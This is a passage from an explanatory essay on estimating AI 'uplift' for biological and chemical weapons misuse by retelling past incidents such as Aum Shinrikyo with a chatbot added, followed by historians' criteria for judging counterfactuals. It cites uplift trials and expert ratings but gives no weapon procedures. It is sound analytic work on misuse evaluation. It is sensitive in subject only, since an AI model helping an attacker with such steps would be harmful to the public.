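# Standards for estimating AI uplift by rewriting past incidents

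## What does it mean to estimate AI uplift by rewriting a past incident?

AI uplift is the increase in what a person or group can achieve with an AI system, compared with a stated baseline without it. The term is used mostly in research on misuse, especially misuse involving biological and chemical weapons, where governments and AI developers want to know how much a chatbot would help someone who meant to do harm. No one can test this directly, so some writers rewrite a past incident instead. They take a real event, usually a failed attack, and retell it as if the attackers had had an AI system, to judge what the AI would have changed.

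Published rewrites are often only a sentence or two long, and much of the reasoning is unstated. An example with nothing at stake makes that reasoning easier to see.

### The parts of the claim

Suppose a man spends a Saturday trying to fix a washing machine that will not drain, and gives up. A friend later says that if he had had a chatbot, he would have fixed it. Her remark is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some fact had been different. The "if" part, that he had a chatbot, is called the antecedent, and the "then" part, that he fixed the machine, is called the consequent.

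The friend assumes, without saying so, that the machine, the tools and the man's patience stay as they were. She also relies on a linking principle, a general belief connecting the antecedent to the consequent: that he failed because he did not know about a clogged filter, that he would have asked the chatbot, that it would have answered correctly, and that he could have acted on the answer. If the pump had burnt out too, clearing the filter would not have fixed the machine.

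The estimate also depends on the baseline, meaning the tools and help the man has without AI. Suppose he owns the manual, has a search engine and knows a neighbour who repairs boilers, but he actually guessed. The chatbot might be a great improvement on guessing and almost none on the manual, so the friend's claim has no definite size until she says which comparison she means. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about weapons research, where the extra risk over existing tools is usually called "marginal risk". It faults an early exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack, because no comparison group attempted the task with the internet alone. The paper's findings about the models of 2023 and 2024 are now out of date, but its objection to a missing baseline still applies.

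The baseline also depends on who the actor is. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, and their lack of expertise and practical ability still limits them. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can pool skills and equipment. States may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff and advanced laboratories. A rewrite about one kind of actor is therefore weak evidence about another without further argument.

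Specialists disagree about what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how different organisations use the word. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, count any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute associates uplift studies with bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has applied it to changes between versions of a model, without comparing human performance. The paper also warns that "uplift" implies improvement, whereas the neutral term "treatment effect" allows for no change or for harm. This matters when rewriting a past incident, because a chatbot might have sent the man to dismantle the wrong part, and asking only how much AI would have helped rules out that possibility.

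### One published example, taken apart

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, discusses the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried and failed to produce biological weapons. One hypothesised reason for the failure, he writes, is that the cult's lead scientist did not grasp a basic point about the material he was working with. In a June 2023 test, ChatGPT readily covered that point. Sandbrink concludes that "this example illustrates how a chatbot could provide helpful information to potential bioterrorists".

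His reasoning has the same parts as the friend's remark, though he leaves some of them for the reader to fill in.

| Part | The washing machine | Sandbrink on Aum Shinrikyo |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedent | The man had a chatbot | The lead scientist had a chatbot |
| Facts held fixed | The machine, the tools, the man's patience | The cult's people, laboratory, money, aims and need for secrecy |
| Linking principle | He failed for want of a fact that a chatbot would have given him | Missing knowledge contributed to the failure, and a chatbot would have supplied it in a form the scientist would use |
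| Consequent | The machine drains | The group has helpful information it lacked |

The linking principle has a weakness. A scientist who has misunderstood something usually does not know it, so he has little reason to ask about it. Sandbrink answers that a language model, unlike a search engine, can provide considerations that the user did not know to raise. Researchers can test that claim about chatbots without knowing anything about Aum Shinrikyo. But testing a model cannot establish whether this particular scientist, who held a doctorate in virology, would have consulted a chatbot on a point he thought he understood.

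The consequent is modest because it covers only receiving helpful information, not building a working weapon, and Sandbrink acknowledges that the cult failed for other reasons as well. He later writes of a different failure by the same group that the scientist "might have succeeded with an AI lab assistant". The antecedent is nearly the same, but the consequent is now completing a technical step, so the linking principle must also cover hands-on work. That includes tacit knowledge, which is skill gained by practice that is hard to put into words. Sandbrink calls the strength of that barrier a crucial open question. Even if the scientist had completed that step, others would have remained. Peppin and colleagues describe a chain of stages between a harmful intention and actual harm, with access to information near the beginning.

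### Why analysts turn to history

The most obvious reason to rewrite past biological attacks is that there is little other evidence. Analysts can look for patterns in thousands of successful and failed cyberattacks. But Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, put the number of biological attacks at "less than a couple dozen throughout all of history" in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026). She added that such a small number makes it hard to say whether a lack of knowledge or something else stops people. Each incident attracts so much attention because there are so few. The uncertainty Batalis describes is also a reason for caution about rewrites, since they usually begin by assuming that a lack of knowledge was the barrier.

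Tests of AI models have not filled the gap. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported strong results on its biological evaluations but found it "hard to translate" them into how useful Claude would be to a real attacker over a project lasting months. It gave three reasons: it does not know who the attackers would be or how skilled, experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, and its testers have to use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

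Later models have not made the judgement easier. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document on capabilities and safeguards published with the model, Anthropic said it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce and use such weapons. Anthropic treated the model as though it could. Part of the evidence came from experts who scored uplift from 0 to 4, where 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the next model's system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described borderline assessments of this kind as "a function of vibes", though he agreed with Anthropic that the newer model had not reached the company's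 higher biological threshold.

A past incident looks attractive by comparison because it involves a real group that spent months or years on the actual task, and the group's training and money are at least partly known. Anthropic's testers have to guess at these things or use substitutes for them. But the incident didn't involve AI, so the analyst has to add it.

Cases in which people used AI are starting to appear, and for these the analyst has to imagine what would have happened without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the part on cyber operations, Anthropic describes uplift as how much more harm was caused "with AI versus without AI". According to a news story on the report carried by the Orlando radio station WDBO, unnamed actors had tried to use the company's models for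 research that could have led to biological weapons. Because Anthropic cut such activity off, these cases show what people attempted with AI but not what they would have achieved. To study the outcome of a whole effort, analysts still have to use earlier incidents.

### Four ways of using the past

The most familiar pattern is to rewrite a failed attack as a successful one. Sandbrink's remarks on Aum Shinrikyo tend toward this pattern, and he briefly applies the same idea to al-Qaeda and Iraq's state weapons programme.

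In another kind of rewrite, a real attack becomes deadlier. Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, by Transformer's count. Transformer's article suggests that the cult might have bungled the operation less with present-day AI systems, which already handle logistics well in some domains. This rewrite requires less invention, because the group had already produced a weapon and used it, but it still requires a reason to think that the cult's planners would have sought the AI's advice and followed it.

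A past success can be used to argue that expertise is not needed. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They use the case to dispute the belief that tacit knowledge protects the public. They draw on it, and on past efforts to document laboratory procedures, to list elements of success that a language model can put into words. The implicit counterfactual is that a similar person with a language model to describe the steps would succeed at other technical projects too, including biological ones. The case is evidence against the idea that only trained specialists can do such work. But the man succeeded without a language model, so the case doesn't directly show what one would add, and extending the argument from explosives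 to biology requires separate justification.

Sceptics draw on the same record for reassurance. Transformer's writer finds "one bit of reassurance" in the fact that attacks remain extremely rare even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. Other sceptics point to failures, and argue that groups with money and trained staff still lacked the practical skill. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written with colleagues at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, report that people often cite tacit knowledge as a reassuring obstacle. They dispute that it is reassuring, arguing that many basic laboratory skills take weeks to learn, although expert judgement takes years. Anyone who cites a past failure as reassurance is also making a counterfactual claim, that "even if they had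 had a chatbot, they would have failed".

That "even if" claim needs as much support as the alarming one, because both depend on a diagnosis of why the attackers failed and a belief about what a chatbot can remedy. If the records are too thin to show that missing knowledge stopped a group, they may well be too thin to show that missing skill did. The rarity of attacks doesn't settle the matter for the sceptic either. Attacks may be rare because few people want to carry one out, as Batalis believes, and that would reveal little about how hard the work is. Causes of failure are difficult to identify even with transcripts to work from, which nobody has for a secret programme of the 1990s. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a further colleague, 2026) reanalysed transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice,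 so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding the novices back.

### Illustration, hypothesis or estimate

How much support a rewrite needs depends on what its writer is trying to do with it.

Some writers rewrite a past incident only to illustrate how AI could help, such as by supplying a fact an attacker lacks. Such an illustration depends little on the historical details. If a historian discovered that Aum Shinrikyo's scientist had understood the point Sandbrink says he missed, Sandbrink would lose his example, but a chatbot could still help another attacker in that way. Sandbrink himself uses the word "illustrates" and gives no probability in that sentence, so it would be unfair to demand one.

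A rewrite raises a hypothesis when the writer proposes that lacking something specific stopped the attackers, and that AI now provides it. This hypothesis can be wrong, and it has implications beyond the incident. If the attackers lacked an explanation that a chatbot can give, then people with a chatbot should do better on comparable harmless tasks than people with only the internet. Sandbrink, who calls the risks he describes "still largely speculative," likewise asks for carefully designed studies of how much AI adds to an internet search.

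Estimating a size is far more demanding. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) contains a simple formula for it,

$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}}$$

where HAI is the performance of people working with AI and H is the performance of people working alone. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people can mend the washing machine with a manual and a search engine, and 50 of every 100 can do it with a chatbot as well. Then U is 2.5. In one of Anthropic's own trials, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average against 25% for those with only the internet, and Anthropic reported the uplift as 2.53 times. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures. The figure measures marks on a plan, then, and an attacker's chance of success might rise by much more or much less.

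*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* presents the ratio as a way to compare results across tasks and studies, since it has no units, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advises researchers not to directly compare uplift figures from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work. The second position is safer for anyone studying past incidents, because two ratios can both equal 2.5 and measure different things. Some developers' safety thresholds do not specify a ratio at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a criticism of one company for setting its threshold at "material uplift" without defining how much uplift is material.

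The formula works poorly for a single failed incident. The observed value of H is zero, so any imagined success makes the ratio infinite. This happens whether the group failed because of a single mistake or had no chance of succeeding, even though those two cases leave very different amounts for an AI system to add.

A rewrite can also include a number that doesn't measure uplift. Transformer's writer estimates that a better-executed attack on the Tokyo subway could have killed hundreds of people, potentially thousands, but says only "maybe" about whether AI would have brought such an attack about. The casualty figure describes the harm of that hypothetical attack. An estimate of uplift would have to include the probability that AI would have led to it.

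## What makes a historical counterfactual credible?

Historians and political scientists have argued for decades over whether anyone can judge a claim about what would have happened. Their debate produced standards for counterfactuals about wars, elections and economies. These standards also apply to rewritten incidents, which likewise have an antecedent, a consequent and a principle linking the two.

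### The case against "what if"

E. H. Carr, a British historian of the Soviet Union, called counterfactuals "parlour games". Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, divides Carr's complaint into three parts. Writers pick one turning point when they could have picked another, guess at everything that follows, and tend to arrive at a past that suits their politics. The historian Richard Evans also made the last point in *Altered Pasts* (2013), writing that "wishful thinking is everywhere" in the genre. Livy's argument that Alexander the Great would have lost if he had invaded Rome may be an early example, since some scholars read it as a veiled comment on the politics of Livy's day.

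Other historians objected to counterfactuals on principle. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, cites A. J. P. Taylor, who held that a historian "should never deal in speculation about what did not happen", and E. P. Thompson, who objected in much ruder terms.

The usual reply is that historians explain events by their causes, and that causal claims imply counterfactuals. Carr himself wrote that "the study of history is a study of causes". Anyone who says that the assassination at Sarajevo caused the First World War implies that the war would probably not have happened without it.

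Levy notes an exception for causes that were sufficient on their own. Identifying such a cause does not show what would have happened without it, because another factor may also have been sufficient. A failure with several sufficient causes is overdetermined. For example, a washing machine with a clogged filter and a burnt-out pump would still not work if only the filter were cleaned. A historian can therefore correctly identify one cause of a failed attack without showing that removing it would have made the attack succeed.

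Lebow adds that historians who reject counterfactuals use them anyway. Carr wrote that Stalin hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without him. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, former Kennedy officials and many scholars maintained that Nikita Khrushchev would never have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had been more decisive in earlier confrontations. Lebow says they had no evidence for this, but it became conventional wisdom and influenced later policy, including the intervention in Vietnam. Evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev years suggested instead that Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve. The counterfactual lasted so long partly because few people recognised it as one.

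Lebow concludes that the difference between factual and counterfactual arguments is "one of degree, not of kind". He argues that much factual history is inference, especially about motives. He and Janice Gross Stein searched archives in four countries and interviewed former policymakers for a book on Cold War crises, but still had no hard evidence of the motives behind some of Kennedy's and Khrushchev's key decisions.

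Some counterfactuals have a great deal of evidence behind them. After the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a Soviet spy inside the CIA, the agency asked a team of experts how it might have identified him earlier. The team imagined procedures the agency could have had in place and asked which would have exposed him. This exercise resembles rewriting an incident with an AI system added. The team could be fairly precise because it knew a lot about Ames's personality and how his Soviet handlers worked.

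Lebow's argument is more convincing about evidence than about whether claims can be checked. A newly opened archive can overturn a claim about what Khrushchev intended, but nobody will observe what he would have done if Kennedy had acted differently. Levy, who defends counterfactuals, grants that claims about the real world are easier to test, at least in principle.

*Forum on "Symposium on Counterfactual Analysis"* (Elman, Ferguson and Mueller, 2017) includes a reply to Evans by Niall Ferguson, the historian who edited *Virtual History*. Ferguson rejects Evans's claim that the genre is inherently conservative and insists that individual choices can change the course of events. The forum also reports the historian Francis Gavin's worry that the method may lead its users to overrate accidents, because accidents and individual decisions are easier to imagine away than deep structures. None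 of these replies removes that worry. Someone rewriting a failed attack could similarly overrate the importance of a missing fact, because it takes one sentence to supply, while a badly run organisation is much harder to imagine away.

### The six criteria

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin were the first to turn such concerns into systematic rules. They proposed six criteria in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), and most later writers have started from these.

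The writer should first state clearly which cause is being changed (the antecedent) and what would have followed (the consequent), and should change only one cause at a time. The claim that there would have been no war if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived June 1914 is too vague. Levy points out that the gunman, Gavrilo Princip, might have missed altogether, missed the archduke and killed his wife, or never fired, and that Austria-Hungary might have responded differently in each case. "No war" could also mean no war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia or no world war, either that summer or over the next several years. But every added detail makes the imagined sequence less probable, so Levy recommends a moderate amount.

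The next criterion is logical consistency, or cotenability. The principles linking the antecedent to the consequent have to be compatible with each other and with the antecedent. An example of Lebow's shows how easily they come apart. Suppose Richard Nixon had won the very close presidential election of 1960. He was more hawkish than Kennedy, so he would have met the Soviet missiles in Cuba with an air strike and not a blockade. But a more hawkish president might well have sent American forces to rescue the faltering Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961. If they had overthrown Fidel Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to receive missiles a year later. The trait that was supposed to produce the air strike has removed the missiles. (A more widely repeated example is Robert Fogel's account of an America without railways.)

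Historical consistency, which most writers call the minimal-rewrite rule, means that the antecedent should change as few well-established facts as possible. The idea goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. A counterfactual in which Archduke Franz Ferdinand survives his visit to Sarajevo easily meets this standard. An accomplice had already tried and failed to kill the archduke that day, and Princip got his chance only because the motorcade took a wrong turn and the car stopped in front of Princip. If the drivers had kept to the planned route, Franz Ferdinand would probably have survived.

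By contrast, the claim that there would have been no Cold War if the Soviet Union had been a democracy breaks the rule badly. Whatever could have made the country democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could attribute the absence of a Cold War to democracy. Levy also looks at why a leader passed over an option. A rewrite in which the leader takes the option is small if an accident kept it from the leader's attention, but if the leader ignored it because the state lacked the resources, the rewrite is large, even though it changes only one decision.

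Theoretical consistency requires the linking principles to agree with well-established theory. In *The Pity of War*, Ferguson argued that "a more militaristic Germany might have averted the First World War", assuming that a more powerful Germany would have behaved with more restraint. Lebow objects that Ferguson gives no grounds for this assumption. With a larger army, German leaders might have felt more confident of victory and more eager to fight. France and Russia would also have responded, and if each had expanded its forces by only half as much as Germany, Germany would have gained nothing.

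Tetlock and Belkin make the same demand about statistical generalisations, and it is easiest to meet where records are good. To find the ages of Britain's war dead, the historian Jay Winter used prewar life insurance data to work out what death rates would have been from 1914 to 1918 if peace had continued, then compared them with the actual rates in each age group. Few counterfactuals have such firm support. Many have been based on the theory that democracies do not fight one another, but Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, notes that Tetlock and Belkin acknowledged criticism of the theory's samples, definitions and handling of confounding variables.

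The last criterion is projectability, which means that the reasoning behind a counterfactual should also yield predictions that someone can check elsewhere. This is meant to exclude generalisations that happen to be true but would not survive a change of circumstances. Virmajoki gives the example of a person who owns only Adidas shirts, which would stop being true as soon as somebody gave them a Nike one.

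Many historical counterfactuals assume that it matters who is in charge. One example is the claim that the United States would not have invaded Iraq under Al Gore. Levy cites a test of that assumption by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that did not. Luck largely determines whether an attempt succeeds, so the comparison is close to an experiment. Successful attempts affected the likelihood of war and of institutional change, while failed ones did not. This is good evidence that leaders matter, although it does not show what Gore would have done.

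Some popular principles are much less projectable. During the Cold War, American specialists supported rival counterfactuals with opposing beliefs about whether the Soviet Union was expansionist or defensive. According to Richard Herrmann and Michael Fischerkeller, neither side had stated its theory in a form that evidence could refute.

Projectability is probably the most valuable of the six criteria for claims about uplift. A counterfactual can be clear, coherent and close to the record and still be wrong, and no one can observe the imagined outcome to check. But people can test the principle linking the change to that outcome, such as Sandbrink's claim that a chatbot will volunteer facts its user did not think to ask for.

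Virmajoki is less hopeful about such tests. A prediction usually depends on several assumptions, so when it fails, any of them may be wrong. Testing is also slow, and people who have to prepare for the future cannot wait for it to finish. Virmajoki would rather map the different pasts that rival theories allow than look for the one correct answer. That is reasonable for the broad political theories Virmajoki discusses, but a claim about what people can do with a chatbot is much narrower, and researchers can test it in weeks.

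### Choosing the facts to hold fixed

Cotenability is harder to apply than the Nixon example suggests. Tetlock and Belkin took the term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who was trying to explain what makes a counterfactual true. Chateaubriand (2011) goes through Goodman's argument, which uses the example of a match.

Suppose a dry, well-made match is lying in its box, with plenty of oxygen around. It seems true that if someone had struck it, it would have lit. A natural first explanation is that the antecedent A, combined with some true facts S and the laws of nature L, implies the consequent C:

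$$A \land S \land L \Rightarrow C$$

Here S includes the facts that the match is dry and well made and that oxygen is present. The match also did not light. Suppose an analyst includes that fact in S and leaves out the dryness. If someone strikes a well-made match in plenty of oxygen and it does not light, the match cannot be dry. So the same method now supports the claim that if someone had struck the match, it would not have been dry. This is absurd, since striking a match does not make it wet.

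Goodman's diagnosis was that S should not include the fact that the match did not light. There is no logical contradiction between striking a match and its staying unlit, but this match would not have stayed unlit if someone had struck it. He therefore allowed into S only facts that are cotenable with the antecedent, meaning facts that would not have become false had the antecedent been true. If A > C stands for "if A had been true, C would have been true", then

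$$S \text{ is cotenable with } A \quad \text{when} \quad A > \text{not-}S \text{ is false.}$$

Goodman set out to explain the sign ">", but his explanation uses it. To find out whether the match would have lit, the analyst must first know whether it would have stayed unlit, which is the same question. Chateaubriand calls the definition "obviously circular", and Goodman recognised the problem himself.

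In her claim about the washing machine, the friend can hold fixed the fact that the man gave up on Saturday evening only if he would have given up then even with a chatbot encouraging him to try one more thing. That is another counterfactual, and she has to judge it from what she knows about him. Two analysts can therefore agree on every recorded fact of an incident and still disagree about the rewrite, and quoting more of the record will not settle their disagreement.

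Tetlock and Belkin's version of cotenability is a more modest check for contradictions, but Virmajoki thinks even this can be too strict. For example, a colony of bacteria that doubles every hour might grow from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. If there had been 8,000 bacteria instead of 4,000, there would have been 16,000 an hour later. This claim makes sense even though the growth rate rules out 8,000 at that point, because we can imagine an outside intervention and then apply the usual principles.

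The philosopher David Lewis built something like that intervention into his own theory. In *Counterfactuals* (1973) he proposed that "if A had been true, C would have been true" holds when some possible world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A and without C. This depends on what "closer" means. If Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would presumably have been a nuclear war, yet a world in which the signal failed would look far more like ours. Lewis therefore gave first priority to avoiding large, widespread violations of natural law, then to matching actual history exactly for as long as possible, then to avoiding small, local violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. In the closest world, history runs as it did until shortly before Nixon acts, a tiny "miracle" makes him press the button, and events then follow the laws of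 nature. A failed signal would need another small miracle, and even then the two histories would not match again, because pressing the button leaves traces. The result is much like the minimal-rewrite rule, and it gives historians a reason to leave the past alone up to the moment of the change. It is less help with what comes afterwards, because historians cannot work out from the laws of nature what a cabinet or a cult would have decided next. Lewis also chose his priorities to fit counterfactuals people already accepted, so his theory is not independent of their judgements.

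### Plausible worlds and miracle worlds

Lebow distinguishes two kinds of counterfactual by how realistic they are meant to be. A plausible-world counterfactual must not violate readers' understanding of what was "technologically, culturally, temporally, or otherwise possible". It must also have a real probability of leading to the outcome in question, which excludes many near misses that would have changed nothing. A miracle-world counterfactual, in a looser sense of "miracle", may break these limits. One of Tetlock and Belkin's examples is the claim that NATO would not have allowed the slaughter of Bosnians if they had been dolphins. Its purpose is to accuse the West of letting its sympathies depend on who the victims were, not to describe a possible Bosnia.

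Lebow puts some serious scholarship in the same category, such as John Mueller's argument that the superpowers would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons. A world without those weapons would require a century of science to have gone differently. Lebow defends such exercises because they make people think about problems they would otherwise ignore. He compares them to epidemiologists' use of deliberately unrealistic values for the virulence of HIV in their equations to learn which measures would best limit its spread.

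Under this defence, a miracle world does not have to meet any real-world test, so it is poor evidence of what would have happened in a particular case. Levy similarly argues that miracle worlds are useful for exploring the logic of a theory, but that explaining a single episode requires an antecedent that could have come about. This distinction matters a great deal for a rewrite that gives a group a technology nobody had at the time.

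### Lebow's complaint and his eight criteria

By 2000 several scholars had proposed rules stricter in some respects than Tetlock and Belkin's. James Fearon wanted to consider only antecedents close in time and space to their consequences. Robyn Dawes accepted a counterfactual inference only if it belonged to a system of statistical relationships supported by reasonable evidence. Jon Elster wanted the inference to come from a theory weak enough to permit the antecedent and strong enough to yield a clear conclusion.

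Lebow found many of these criteria, including some of Tetlock and Belkin's, "unrealistic and overly restrictive". He argues that political science has no established laws from which to derive counterfactuals, and that its practitioners cannot agree on what a good theory is. Its theories mostly concern large structures, such as systems of government or the balance of power, and a writer who varies those has to change far more history than the minimal-rewrite rule allows. The most believable antecedents are illnesses, wrong turns and undelivered messages, which no theory of politics covers. Lebow also quotes the political scientist Steven Weber against Fearon. The proximity rule requires a rather complete understanding of how causes lead to effects, and if we had that understanding, "we would no longer need counterfactuals".

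He solves this by matching the standard to the purpose. Scientific validation matters only to someone testing a proposition or a theory. For someone trying to loosen fixed assumptions, it matters more that the argument is clear, complete and logically consistent. That second standard is fair for a rewrite meant only as an illustration, but a rewrite offered as an estimate of uplift needs scientific validation, because the estimate is a proposition that readers may act on.

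Lebow proposes eight criteria for plausible worlds, four of them adapted from Tetlock and Belkin. He expands the clarity criterion by asking writers to specify the conditions the antecedent would have needed. For example, some historians have argued that timely public health measures could have greatly reduced deaths from the Black Death. Fourteenth-century towns would first have had to believe that human action could affect the spread of disease, and then to impose harsh trade restrictions over their merchants' objections. Neither condition was realistic. Lebow keeps cotenability and the minimal-rewrite rule, but adds to the latter that the nature of the changes matters more than their number, so several small, realistic changes can be better than a single far-fetched one. For theoretical consistency, he requires only that writers name the theories, findings or assumptions they rely on,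 so that readers can judge for themselves.

A fifth criterion comes from later work by Tetlock and concerns probability. If a story has n steps, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of each step given the ones before it, the probability of the whole story is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If each step in a story has a probability of 50%, a five-step story has a probability of about 3%, and an eight-step story about 0.4%. Lebow illustrates this with a deliberately far-fetched tale in which Mozart lives to 65 and Europe is spared both world wars. A low probability for one alternative does not mean that what actually happened was inevitable, because there were many other alternatives.

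The remaining three criteria are Lebow's own, and all concern side effects. The first is that the changes needed to make the antecedent possible must not undermine it. Nixon could not have been president in 1962 without winning in 1960, and the political conditions that gave him victory might also have altered Soviet policy. The second is to recognise that causes are connected. Lebow compares history to a spring mattress, in which cutting one spring shifts the others. The third is to consider what would happen after the consequent. Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker argue that the Spanish Armada came close to landing an army in 1588 and that the army would almost certainly have conquered England. But they also think the next Spanish king would have struggled to hold the country and the English would soon have thrown off his rule.

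Lebow's list does not include statistical consistency or projectability. He accepts that his criteria can therefore weed out poor counterfactuals but cannot validate good ones.

Levy restores a milder form of the empirical requirement. He treats statistical support and projectability as part of theoretical consistency, and accepts evidence such as documents and case studies where statistics are lacking. He also asks for short causal chains and an accurate description of conditions at the point where the counterfactual departs from history.

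Levy's most useful addition, taken from the political scientist Frank Harvey, is that writers should compare rival counterfactuals. Discussions of the Iraq War usually compare a world in which Bush was president and the war happened with one in which Gore was president and it did not. They neglect the possibility that Gore was president and the war happened anyway. Harvey studied the beliefs of Gore and his likely advisers, the failures of American intelligence and the state of public opinion, and concluded that this was the more plausible alternative. For a failed attack, the neglected possibility is that the group has an AI system and still fails.

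Even careful writers who follow similar rules can reach opposite conclusions. Lebow argues that if Franz Ferdinand had lived, the growth of Russian power would have forced Germany to adopt a defensive strategy by 1917, making war much less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have foreseen this and had strong reason to fight before it happened. Both start from the same minimal rewrite but disagree about how German leaders would have behaved, and only evidence about those leaders can help decide who is right.

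Scholars also still disagree about the criteria. Elman and colleagues report that Ferguson would drop theoretical consistency because he thinks no generalisation in history is well established. He is stricter than the others about evidence, admitting only alternatives that surviving records show people at the time considered. Lebow complains that this rules out every accident and impulse, and Levy adds that people in repressive states may be afraid to write their thoughts down. Ferguson asks how else a historian could know what they had in mind. Both sides of this argument apply to secret weapons programmes, whose members also have good reason not to keep full records. The lack of a document proves little about what they considered, but without one the analyst has to guess.

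| Question to ask of a counterfactual | Who supports it | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Are the antecedent, the consequent and the route between them clear? | Tetlock and Belkin; Lebow; Levy | Levy warns that too much detail makes the story improbable |
| Can the antecedent, the fixed facts and the linking principles all be true together? | Goodman; Tetlock and Belkin; Lebow; Levy | Virmajoki allows an antecedent that the principles themselves rule out |
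| Does the antecedent change as little history as possible? | Max Weber; Tetlock and Belkin; Lebow; Levy | Lebow cares more about the kind of change than the number; Ferguson admits only recorded alternatives |
| Do the linking principles fit established theory? | Tetlock and Belkin; Elster; Levy | Lebow asks only for disclosure; Ferguson rejects the test |
| Do they fit the statistics? | Tetlock and Belkin; Dawes | Dawes makes this essential; Levy accepts other evidence; Lebow leaves it out |
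| Do they yield predictions that hold up elsewhere? | Tetlock and Belkin; Levy | Lebow leaves it out; Virmajoki doubts that testing can settle disputes |
| Is the chain of events short and reasonably probable? | Fearon; Lebow; Levy | Lebow finds Fearon's version too restrictive |
| What else would have changed? | Lebow; Levy | Lebow gives this separate criteria; Levy treats it under cotenability |
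| Could later events have restored the original outcome? | Lebow; Levy | They agree on the test but reach opposite verdicts on 1914 |
| Is it more plausible than the rival counterfactual? | Harvey; Levy | Lebow asks for alternative futures, without a formal contest between them |

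## Can AI be put into the past without changing everything else?

Historians find it easiest to defend counterfactuals about things that nearly happened, such as a driver keeping to the planned route. "They had AI" is a different kind of counterfactual. When Aum Shinrikyo was trying to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, nobody had a chatbot that could answer a scientist's questions. Anyone who adds one to the story has to decide where it came from or move the story to a time when chatbots exist.

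### A chatbot in 1990

Training a language model takes enormous amounts of digital text and large numbers of fast, specialised chips. In 1990 the World Wide Web had not yet opened to the public, most scientific journals existed only on paper, and no computer came close to the necessary power. Building a chatbot by then would have required computing to advance decades faster than it did. Those advances would have changed 1990 for everybody, including the police, the universities and the cult's suppliers.

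This version changes far too much history to satisfy the minimal-rewrite rule. Lebow calls a Cold War without nuclear weapons a "miracle world" for much the same reason. He accepts that a realistic change might have altered when those weapons arrived, but having chatbots arrive thirty years earlier changes much more than timing.

The writer could instead leave the rest of 1990 alone and have a chatbot appear in the cult's laboratory. This changes few facts, but nothing in the circumstances of 1990 would have produced a lone chatbot. Lebow raises the same objection to Pascal's remark that history might have gone differently if Cleopatra's nose had been less attractive. He accepts that small changes can have large effects, but he argues that a good counterfactual needs "compelling mechanisms" to bring it about, and nothing in the circumstances would have given Cleopatra a different nose.

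Assuming that only one group had a chatbot also makes cotenability doubtful, because the facts held fixed might not have stayed true. The group could have used the only such machine in the world to make money or recruit, and its plans might well have changed, but the rewrite leaves them unchanged.

A model may also have learned what the cult got wrong from people who studied it. Sandbrink's account of its failure draws on a 2014 book about the barriers to biological weapons, and he also cites a 2012 report on the cult. Text of this kind was available to the companies that trained the chatbots of 2023. If the cult had succeeded with the model's help, nobody would have written those studies, and the model could not have learned from them.

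This matters more for lessons that investigators learned only by reconstructing the cult's failure than for advice in ordinary textbooks, which would be in the model's training text whether or not the cult had failed. A model trained only on text from before 1990 would avoid the problem, but a test of ChatGPT is weak evidence about what that model could do.

### America without railways

Economic historians have the most experience with imagining the past with a whole technology changed, and their best-known example is Robert Fogel's work on American railways. By 1960 many scholars believed that the railways had been indispensable to the country's growth. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, Fogel (1962) objected that their evidence showed only that the railways and the economy had grown together.

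The railways had taken most of the freight from boats, but a small advantage could have caused that. Fogel imagines a Chicago merchant who makes nine cents' profit on a bushel of wheat. If rail transport saves him two cents a bushel, his profit rises by 22%, so he and his competitors have a strong reason to stop using boats. Yet if all the wheat moved to rail, the country would save only $3.3 million. Similarly, a group might consult a chatbot at every stage just because it was slightly quicker than a library, so heavy use alone would not show large uplift.

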